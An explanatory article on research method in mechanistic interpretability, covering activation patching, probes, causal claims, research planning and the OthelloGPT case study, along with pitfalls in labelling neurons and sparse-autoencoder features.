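# Research Method in Mechanistic Interpretability: From Question to Result, and How Projects Go Wrong

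## What does a mechanistic interpretability project try to establish?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain the behaviour of artificial neural networks by the computations inside them. Developers choose how to train a network, but nobody designs the procedure it ends up using to turn an input into an output. The weights, millions or billions of numbers set during training, determine that procedure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that researchers can read every weight, repeat every experiment exactly and alter any internal value, but still don't know how the network reaches its answers.

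*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces mechanistic interpretability to 1980s studies of how networks represent concepts, which predate the field's name. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers mostly catalogued what information they could extract from a network's layers. In 2020, researchers in a programme called "Circuits" began to describe networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights.

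Researchers disagree about what would count as success. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that someone understands a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as finer control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for falsifiable explanations that trace the causal steps from input to output without gaps.

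### A transformer and one sentence

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each token's position. Every later part of the network adds its output to this total. In each of the layers that follow, attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a block of neurons transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token that could come next.

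The example throughout is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences of this form in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

A logit is the network's score for a possible next token. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The sum cancels out, so the difference depends only on the ratio of the two names' probabilities. At 0 they are equally likely, and at 3 "Mary" is about 20 times as likely as "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences.

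### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In the example, a researcher could collect activations at the final "to" across thousands of sentences and train a probe to predict which name occurs twice. Probing does not change how the network runs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its activation to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced activations with their average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed information about which person had which role but kept the grammar.

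Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the usual procedure as three runs: a clean run on the original sentence, a corrupted run on an altered sentence, and a patched run on the altered sentence with one activation copied from the clean run. They would corrupt the example by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", the copied activation carried something that mattered to the choice.

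Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations or subtracts it from them. A researcher might average the activations at "to" over sentences whose answer is "Mary" and subtract the average over sentences whose answer is "John". The researcher then adds the resulting vector during a new run to see whether "Mary" becomes more likely.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its training rewards close reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. A researcher might hope to find a feature that becomes active when a name appears for the second time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that the original network's features are directions and that few of them are active at any moment.

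### What a patching number means

Zhang and Nanda express the effect of a patch as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change this difference, and 1 means the patch fully restored its clean value.

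In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run, so the model favours "John" in the corrupted run. A researcher copies one attention head's clean activation into the corrupted run, and the logit difference rises to 2.0. The recovery is (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75.

So on this pair of sentences, that head's clean activation was enough to move the output three quarters of the way back. This is a causal result because the researcher changed one thing and watched the output change.

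This result doesn't show that the head does three quarters of the computation, because recoveries for different components needn't add up to 1. Copying the entire residual stream at the last position, after the last layer, gives a recovery of 1 on any task but doesn't show how the network does the task. A late component's recovery can also reflect work done by earlier ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a made-up network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, patching the neuron restores the answer completely and patching the head restores nothing, although the network can't do the task without the head. Readers should therefore be careful with the rule in *PatchLens*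 (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information lay elsewhere.

Nor does 0.75 show that the model needs the head. Heimersheim and Nanda separate activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it. Testing for necessity means patching in the other direction, from the corrupted sentence into the clean run, and seeing whether "Mary" loses its lead. The two directions can give different answers, for instance when a second head can do the same job. (Patching can also mislead in other ways, which need a fuller treatment.)

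The number also depends on the researcher's choice of corrupted sentence. A patch can only reveal components that process the difference between the two inputs. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses who gives and who receives. Changing it to "Alice" removes the repetition, so the same experiment can now reveal components that respond to a repeated name. Neither choice would reveal what makes the model expect a name, because a name should come next in both the original and the corrupted sentence. The result also may not hold for sentences that weren't tested.

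The measured recovery also depends on the scale. If the researcher in the invented case had measured the probability of "Mary" with "John" as the only alternative, the three runs would have given about 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, and the recovery would have been about 0.90.

### Four claims of rising strength

The tools differ in what they can establish, and projects differ in how much they claim. The four claims below are about the same sentence and are ordered from weakest to strongest.

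| Claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model shows a behaviour | GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" | Outputs on many varied sentences, with a stated measure |
| Information about a property is present inside | Activations at "to" reveal which name occurs twice | A probe that predicts the property on new sentences better than a baseline does |
| Changing a component changes the behaviour | Replacing one head's activation shrinks the lead of "Mary" | An intervention, compared with the normal run and with the same intervention on other components |
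| Named components carry out a stated algorithm that also predicts new cases | Particular heads find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other | Tests of each step inside the network, and correct predictions for sentences that played no part in finding the algorithm |

Even the weakest claim depends on how one measures it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. A later audit of the same model, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports 79.7% accuracy on the task. These figures are compatible, because the 99.3% figure compares only two names and ignores every other word the model might produce, and the two projects may also have used different sentences. But researchers who set out to explain "how the model does this task" ought to specify which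 measure of success they mean, because explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" may not explain why it produces a name at all.

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from earlier philosophical work three conditions that a pattern of activations should meet to count as representing a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it hurts performance. Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent, which means that inserting information from another input should make the model behave as if the current input had a property it lacks. In the example, a researcher could patch in activations from a sentence where Mary is the repeated name and check that the model now answers "John". A probe can test only the first condition, and the other two require an intervention.

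The fourth claim requires much more. Wang and colleagues proposed a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They assigned the steps to groups of attention heads in a circuit of 26 heads. They also describe the task with a simpler rule: choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. The two rules always agree on the paper's sentences, but they give different results for a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store and John felt tired, Mary gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so the three-step algorithm has no name left to output, while the simpler rule still gives "John". A researcher who tests only the original kind of sentence can't tell which rule the network follows, if either, so the claim needs to include predictions for new cases.

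Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only produces the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. Only the second kind would support a claim about mechanism.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains more formally why these claims need different evidence. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. Claims on the lowest rung, association, are about whether two things occur together. Claims on the second, intervention, are about what happens on average when someone changes one of them. Claims on the third, counterfactuals, are about what would have happened in a single past case if one thing had been different, given what actually happened. Evidence from a lower rung isn't enough to support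 a claim on a higher one.

One behavior a project might study is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusals, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This result doesn't justify calling it *the* refusal mechanism or expecting the effect to hold against new ways of tricking the model. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

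Probes stay on the first rung, as do SAE features until someone intervenes on them. Ablation, patching and steering reach the second. Researchers are perhaps most tempted to claim a higher rung when they use steering. A direction that reliably produces refusals gives control over the behaviour, but it may mix several concepts or work by a route the model doesn't normally take.

The line between the second and third rungs is harder to draw for a neural network than for a medical trial, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same sentence with one activation changed, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching is still not a true counterfactual, because it doesn't include a model of which other factors to hold fixed. They list when the two coincide in transformers as an open question. Rerunning the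 network seems to answer counterfactual questions about raw activations well enough, but questions about concepts are harder. For example, researchers can't answer "What if the model had not represented that John occurs twice?" until they have established which activations represent it.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers word their claims more strongly than the evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed the method and wording of each on the ladder. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method, often by calling the result of a patching experiment "the circuit". The share fell to 47.0% when they excluded cases that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb. Language models did most of the labelling, under human oversight, and the share of the same claims marked as overworded ranged from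 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model. The problem therefore looks common, but the estimate of about half is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues warn that it concerns wording and is not evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

Some of the trouble is that the same word can be used for claims of different strengths. Joshi and colleagues' labelling guide puts "encodes" on the third rung, with "computes" and "stores", but their checklist for other researchers, in the same paper, gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only association.

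## How does a vague question become a tested hypothesis?

Few projects begin with a claim precise enough to test. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Neel Nanda gives a typical starting question: what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat? No single experiment could answer that. Researchers might later narrow it to whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special token that marks the end of the user's turn. They can say in advance what evidence would count for or against that.

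### Four stages

Nanda divides the work into four stages, each with its own aim.

| Stage | Aim | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Find a question worth the time | The researcher knows roughly what earlier work has settled and what remains open |
| Exploration | Gain information | The researcher can write down specific hypotheses and knows what evidence would bear on them |
| Understanding | Test those hypotheses | The evidence has fairly well convinced the researcher that they are true or false |
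| Distillation | Reduce the findings to a few well-supported claims and communicate them | The case for each claim would persuade a sceptical reader |

The order isn't strict. If a test gives a result that makes no sense under any of the hypotheses, or the researcher realises that a hypothesis was badly posed, it is time to explore again for a while. Writing up often exposes missing experiments, so Nanda usually tells the people he supervises to start writing a month before a conference deadline. If the findings turn out messier than they seemed, he considers it normal to go back to testing, or even to exploration.

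Distillation also needs stronger evidence than the researcher's conviction. A researcher whose result has passed dozens of small checks may be right to believe it, but readers haven't seen those checks.

For a first project, Nanda suggests taking a question from a mentor or extending a published paper, because choosing good problems takes judgement that beginners haven't had time to develop. He says the scheme as a whole has worked for him and others but may not suit everyone.

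### Exploring without a hypothesis

Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a clear goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next experiment, and they feel bad when they don't. But much of the work in exploration is working out which questions to ask. In the chat example, the hard part might be realising that it matters where the model stores information about the prompt. Turning that into a precise hypothesis is often easy.

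Nanda's remedy is a stock of standard experiments that a researcher can run without knowing what the results will be, such as plotting activations in several ways or patching one layer after another. He recommends choosing the experiment from which the researcher is likely to learn the most per unit of time, and trying something different if they haven't learned anything recently.

A researcher who finds a plausible hypothesis can easily become attached to it and stop looking for others. Nanda advises putting most of one's probability on an explanation one hasn't thought of yet, and checking for unexplained anomalies before moving on. The researcher should also ask how likely a result was under each hypothesis, not only whether it fits the favoured one. Suppose a result had a 90% chance under hypothesis A and an 80% chance under hypothesis B. The result fits A well, but it multiplies the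 odds of A against B by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If it had only a 10% chance under B, it would multiply the odds by 9.

Too much scepticism at this stage also does harm. A researcher who refuses to reason from an unproven hypothesis can't work out what it predicts, and so can't design an experiment to test it.

All of this depends on getting results quickly. Early experiments mostly have to run one after another, because each result affects what is worth trying next. Thirty such steps take 30 hours if each result takes an hour, but a month if each takes a day. Nanda therefore recommends testing code on the smallest usable model, training on a little data first, and running a rough experiment before a slow, conclusive one. Short feedback loops also limit the harm from mistakes, since a researcher who believes something false will soon find evidence against it.

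### Which step to do first

When every part of a project must succeed, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with the part most likely to fail per unit of time. In his essay "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process", he explains that many people are tempted to start with the easiest part. If a hard part then fails, they often have to rethink the whole plan, and their work on the easy parts is wasted. Starting with the hardest part isn't quite right either, because a task can seem hard only because it takes a long time.

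Take an invented project with two steps. Step A takes 10 days and fails 20% of the time. Step B takes 2 days and fails 50% of the time. The researcher finds out whether a step has failed only at its end, and a failure in either ends the project. The expected time is the length of the first step plus the length of the second multiplied by the chance of reaching it:

$$\text{A first: } 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 11.6 \text{ days}$$

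$$\text{B first: } 2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7 \text{ days}$$

The project has a 40% chance of success in either order, and a successful project always takes 12 days. Starting with B saves 4.6 days on average because half of all attempts end after two days.

Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026) give the general rule for this simple case, in which the researcher makes one attempt at each step. If $p$ is a step's chance of success and $t$ its length (or cost), B should come first when

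$$\frac{1-p_B}{t_B} > \frac{1-p_A}{t_A}$$

For the invented project, the left side is 0.5/2 = 0.25 per day and the right side is 0.2/10 = 0.02 per day.

The best order can change if failures show up partway through a step. Steinhardt compares an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time with a hard one that takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end, the easy task should come first. He then assumes a failure is equally likely to appear in each minute of work. The failure rate becomes $-\ln(p)/t$, which is about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should come first by a small margin. In the invented project, B comes first under either assumption.

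Real research is less tidy than either calculation. Smirnov and colleagues point out that it is no longer obvious which part to try first, or when to switch, when people can work on a part for a while without success and gradually lose confidence in it. Steinhardt says that he made up his numbers and that nobody can estimate such chances well. He sorts tasks into rough groups by their chance of success. His evidence that this works is his own output, which rose from little progress in over a year to about one project every four months, though he says other changes contributed.

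Steinhardt advises researchers to look for easily obtained evidence about every part of a project before completing any of them, which is often better than just choosing an order for the parts. Someone who needs a large dataset, for example, can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before spending days on the rest. He also warns that a failed attempt may be only one of a thousand ways to carry out an idea, so the researcher should find out why it failed before abandoning the idea or trying a close variant.

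### A network that saw only Othello moves

Nanda's project on the board game Othello shows how the stages work in practice, because he published his false starts along with his results. He started from a finding by other researchers.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so it is hard to tell from the list of moves alone what the board looks like.

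Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its input was a list of squares, with no board, rules or colours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another version on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On the excluded games, its error rate was only 0.02%.

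These results show that the network had learned something general, but they don't show that it kept track of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the question with a crow that sits outside a window and hears the moves of many games but never sees the board. The crow begins to call out moves, nearly all legal. The players look outside and find two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches their game. Finding the seeds is like a successful probe. To show that the crow relies on them, the players would have to move a seed and check whether its calls changed.

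Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, was wrong on 20.4% of squares. A non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, was wrong on 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the best non-linear probe was wrong on 25.4%, so the low error depended on what the trained network had learned.

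They then changed the activations until the non-linear probe reported a different colour for one chosen square. They started partway through the network and repeated the edit at every later layer. To score the edits, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 positions that could arise in legal play, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach. Li and colleagues concluded that the network used an internal board and that its form was "nonlinear in an essential way".

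### Two explanations for the same probes

Nanda chose to study this result because it conflicted with his view that networks generally represent features as directions, which a linear probe should be able to read. If he was wrong, it would matter well beyond Othello, because steering and sparse autoencoders rely on the same idea.

Two explanations could account for why the linear colour probe failed and the non-linear one succeeded. The network may have stored the colours in a truly non-linear form, or it may have stored simpler features as directions, which the non-linear probe combined to work out the colours. Nanda considered the edits moderate evidence for the first explanation, because the network seemed able to use whatever the probe had found.

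Nanda later learned that Chris Olah, a prominent interpretability researcher, had discussed the same question with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors. As Nanda understood it, Olah had predicted in advance that the probe was doing its own computation on an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg expected a truly non-linear one. Olah's prediction meant nobody could dismiss a linear explanation as invented to fit the result, though he hadn't predicted which features the network stored.

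### The neuron that changed sides

Nanda had no clear next step when he started exploring, so he plotted how much each layer's output raised or lowered the scores of possible moves. Some layers mattered much more than others. He then looked at which earlier moves each attention head drew on, but made little progress. Some heads attended only to every second move. This was the first clue, but he didn't notice it at the time.

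He turned to activation patching. He wanted to compare two legal games with similar boards, but such pairs were hard to construct, so he took the first 30 moves of one arbitrary game and changed the last move. This made one square, C0 in his numbering, illegal instead of legal. He knew this was a very narrow case to study.

When he patched individual neurons, one had a surprisingly large effect. In this pair of games, copying the clean activation of neuron 1393 in layer 5 into the corrupted run recovered 75% of the difference in the score for C0. He also copied corrupted activations into the clean run and found that no single neuron, including this one, was necessary for the clean prediction.

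He dropped his other leads to find out what this neuron responded to. He took the 30 moves across 50 games on which it was most active and looked at the boards. On some boards, D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one, and on others the colours were reversed. Within a game, the neuron tended to become active on every second move.

The two patterns turned out to be the same once Nanda accounted for whose turn it was. In both, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 are consecutive squares on a diagonal, so playing on C0 would trap the disc on D1. The neuron was detecting one of the patterns that make C0 a legal move.

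This suggested the new hypothesis that the network labels discs "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". These labels suit the task because the network has to predict moves for both players and the rules are the same for both.

### Why a linear probe for "black" fails

A disc's colour, $c$, is +1 for black and −1 for white. The turn, $m$, is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The new hypothesis is that the network stores the product $r = c \times m$, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs".

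| Disc | Player to move | Stored value $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

The value $r$ for a black disc switches between $1$ and $-1$ with every turn. A linear probe computes a score $wr + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fixed numbers, and classifies the disc as black if the score is above zero. To classify a black disc correctly on both players' turns, $w + b$ and $-w + b$ must both be positive. Their sum is $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. For a white disc, the same two scores must be negative, so $b$ must be negative, and no linear probe of this value can classify both colours correctly on every turn.

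Giving the probe the turn as well doesn't help. Its score becomes $wr + vm + b$. The two scores for a black disc, $w + v + b$ and $-w - v + b$, again add up to $2b$, and so do the two for a white disc, $-w + v + b$ and $w - v + b$. So $b$ would again have to be both positive and negative.

A non-linear probe can recover the colour $c$ from $r$ and $m$, because $c = r \times m$. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' non-linear probe had learned to do this.

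The explanation also fits the size of the linear probe's error. Always answering "empty" was wrong 47% of the time in Li and colleagues' data, so about 47% of squares held a disc. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on half of those, or about 23.5% of all squares. The best linear probe did only slightly better, with an error rate of 20.4%.

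### From a quick test to a systematic one

The hypothesis was quick to test. If it was right, a linear probe should succeed with the labels changed to "mine" and "theirs", and a linear colour probe should succeed on black's turns alone, because the sign then never flips. Nanda was tempted to study more neurons first, but he trained the probes straight away. His own advice about leaving exploration too soon suggests this was risky, but if the probes had failed, he would have lost little time and learned a lot.

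The probes were almost perfectly accurate. A probe trained only on black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns after he swapped the meaning of its answers. To test whether the network used the information the probes read, he intervened after layer 4, reversing the sign of the activation's component along the "mine minus theirs" direction for one square. In the first case he tried, the network's predicted moves became legal for the edited board. Li and colleagues had needed many small adjustments, guided by a non-linear probe, to get the same effect.

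Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours over two and a half days. That doesn't include the write-up, which took another month of his spare time, or the earlier work of Li and colleagues, who had trained the network and published its weights, data and code. Nanda also had years of experience in the field. His later attempts at similar quick projects were much less successful, partly, he thought, because he hadn't cleared enough time for them. He also warned readers against drawing general lessons from one unusually fruitful case.

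Nanda called the interventions the weakest part of the work. He had tried a handful of cases rather than a systematic set, though he hadn't selected them for success. Later cases worked only after he changed how strongly he pushed along the direction, and one gave a good result only when he moved the edit to layer 3. Even after successful edits, the newly legal moves often scored lower than the moves that had been legal all along. His probes also had an easier task than Li and colleagues' because he left out the first and last five moves of each game.

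In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea on 1,000 games kept out of training. Wattenberg, who had expected a non-linear representation, was now a co-author. The linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was correct on up to 99.6% of squares. A linear probe for black and white reached only 75.0%, and the non-linear colour probe reached 98.7%.

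They also repeated the intervention on 1,000 test cases, this time adding the linear direction at each layer and using Li and colleagues' scoring. This left an average of 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the older non-linear method and 2.72 with no intervention. The predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, which may be why Nanda's single-layer edits had been so fragile.

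The new result left much of the original finding intact. Li and colleagues were right that the network kept a representation of the board and used it to choose moves. A linear probe can't recover the colours, but the network doesn't seem to work with colours. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the lesson that a model's variables may not be the ones people expect.

Nanda and colleagues also point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what the researcher is looking for. For example, a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity, represents squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly. So when a linear probe fails, the network may still represent the same information linearly in another form, which is easy to test by training probes on other labels.

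### How far does the network have a world model?

If a world model means only an internal record of the board, the evidence for one in this network is good. That evidence would be weaker if the probes could score well without the network working out which discs had flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with predictions from a simplified record of the moves, which includes whether a square has been played, by which player and how long ago, but leaves out all flips. Only probe accuracy above the accuracy of these predictions is evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The paper concludes that the case for a world model is strongest when the labels are relative to the player about to move.

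The same analysis found that the network predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions but in only 98.67% after a pass, which happens when a player has no legal move and must miss a turn. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, which should make labels that depend on whose turn it is harder to track, though nobody has shown that this causes the extra errors.

The board record also explains only part of how the network chooses its moves. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer their probes could read the correct board and at which layer the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about halfway through a game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when the probes had to read only the discs that made each move legal. Late in the game most squares are full and an empty square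 is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's record of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. They also raise the possibility that early layers make a rough prediction and later layers use the board to correct it.

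Another question is how the network works out the board. This transformer can't update it one move at a time, as a person would, because each position has only eight layers of computation. When it processes a new move, it also can't start from the finished board at the previous move, because that board exists only in later layers.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the network combines many local rules instead. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 is really "mine", and later layers correct the mistake.

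Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in how the network predicts moves. Of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, 75.2% belonged to a small group of patterns that at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 detected almost perfectly. These neurons had modest individual effects. Ablating them in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned only a large collection of local rules, but they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact procedure.

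Later work has mostly built on this picture. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe which board conditions activate each neuron, but it still describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to predict moves. A board representation and a collection of local rules are compatible, since the network may use the rules to compute the board. But the local rules make it harder to say that the network has learned Othello's rules as a person would state them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the network as having an internal model of both the board and the rules, though the evidence is much stronger for the board.

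Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how well the network follows the rules by adding up the probability it gave to all illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. This doesn't contradict the 0.01% error rate reported by Li and colleagues, because they checked only the network's most likely move, which can be legal even when illegal moves get some probability.

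Cao and colleagues also asked whether they could tell from the activations when a game includes an illegal move. They measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, without training a detector on labelled examples. When one illegal and one legal move were picked at random, the illegal one scored as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Trained linear probes separated legal from illegal moves accurately. Both results are correlations, and Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether changing these activations would make the network break the rules.

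All the results so far concern the network trained on random games. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and others had found much weaker evidence of a world model in a version trained on real championship games. That network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it went on to produce were invalid. Li and colleagues' own championship network had also done worse than their random-game network. Its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares. Although the two networks have the same design, a finding about the board in one may not hold for the other, let alone for a language model.

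## Why can a striking example mislead?

Nanda worked out what his Othello neuron detected by looking at the 30 moves on which it was most active. Researchers commonly interpret neurons and SAE features this way. They run the model on a large collection of text, pick out the passages that activate the feature most, look for a shared theme and name the feature after it. For example, if the top twenty passages all mention a day of the week, they call it the "days of the week" feature.

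Reading only the passages that activate a feature most strongly is quick and often suggests a good hypothesis, but it covers very little of what the feature does. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a paper on a new SAE design, assumes that these passages represent the feature's core meaning. Weaker activations may follow a different theme, or none. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label features. Given only top examples, the model often wrote labels that were concise and accurate for those examples but missed the rest of the activation range. Sampling from the whole range made some labels too broad to mean much.

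### The same neuron on different text

The theme can also depend on which text the researcher searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. They used sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, a dataset of questions paired with Wikipedia sentences, ordinary Wikipedia text, and books. For each collection, they found the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron, and annotators looked for a pattern those sentences shared.

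The annotators often found a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences from one collection of text, but the same neuron could show a quite different pattern in another. In a hypothetical case, a neuron's top sentences might all be about historical dates when they come from Wikipedia, but all be angry dialogue when they come from novels. A researcher who had only Wikipedia would call it a date neuron and see nothing to suggest that the label was incomplete. Directions that combine many neurons produced the same illusion.

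Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main explanations. One is that any common collection of text covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things and the collection contains only one of them, the neuron will seem to have a single meaning there.

The other explanation is that BERT tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar activations, so they lie close together in activation space. The sentences furthest along a direction often come from the same part of that space, so they share a theme even if the direction has little to do with that theme. The paper also considered annotator error, since people can see a pattern in sentences that have nothing in common.

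Their main advice is to test an interpretation on several datasets. If the theme changes between datasets, the neuron may still have one function that is more abstract than either theme, but the original name is wrong or incomplete.

SAEs are meant to separate the several meanings of a neuron, but which features a researcher sees still depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues examined an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. An average of 15% of the features never activated on one sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

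### Looking for counterexamples

Top examples can't reveal passages that have the theme but leave the feature inactive. A researcher has to go looking for them.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had published about 300,000 of these labels, each with a score. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. A language model wrote sentences that fit each label, and the researchers searched a large body of text for sentences that activated the neuron but didn't fit the label.

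An average of 64% of the test sentences that fit a label activated the neuron, and only half of the test sentences that activated the neuron fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and it also responded to one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues had chosen sentences to expose errors, so these aren't the error rates to expect on ordinary text. But the labels were supposed to be among the best available, and within the sample, labels with higher scores didn't have fewer errors.

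When a label fails to predict a feature's activations, either the label or the feature may be bad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these possibilities in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing features without labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages that activated it.

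Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features from an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features that looked clearest missed at least half of the passages that should have activated them. They had to leave out nearly 80% of the features they first sampled, mostly because those features were rare or stopped responding when the passage was shortened. This may have favoured simple features, so the true share may be higher.

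To check whether the new passages were really similar to a feature's activating examples, people compared them without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They rated all the passages written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated. Unrelated passages are worth including whenever people judge whether examples share a theme, because they help catch annotators who see a shared theme where there is none.

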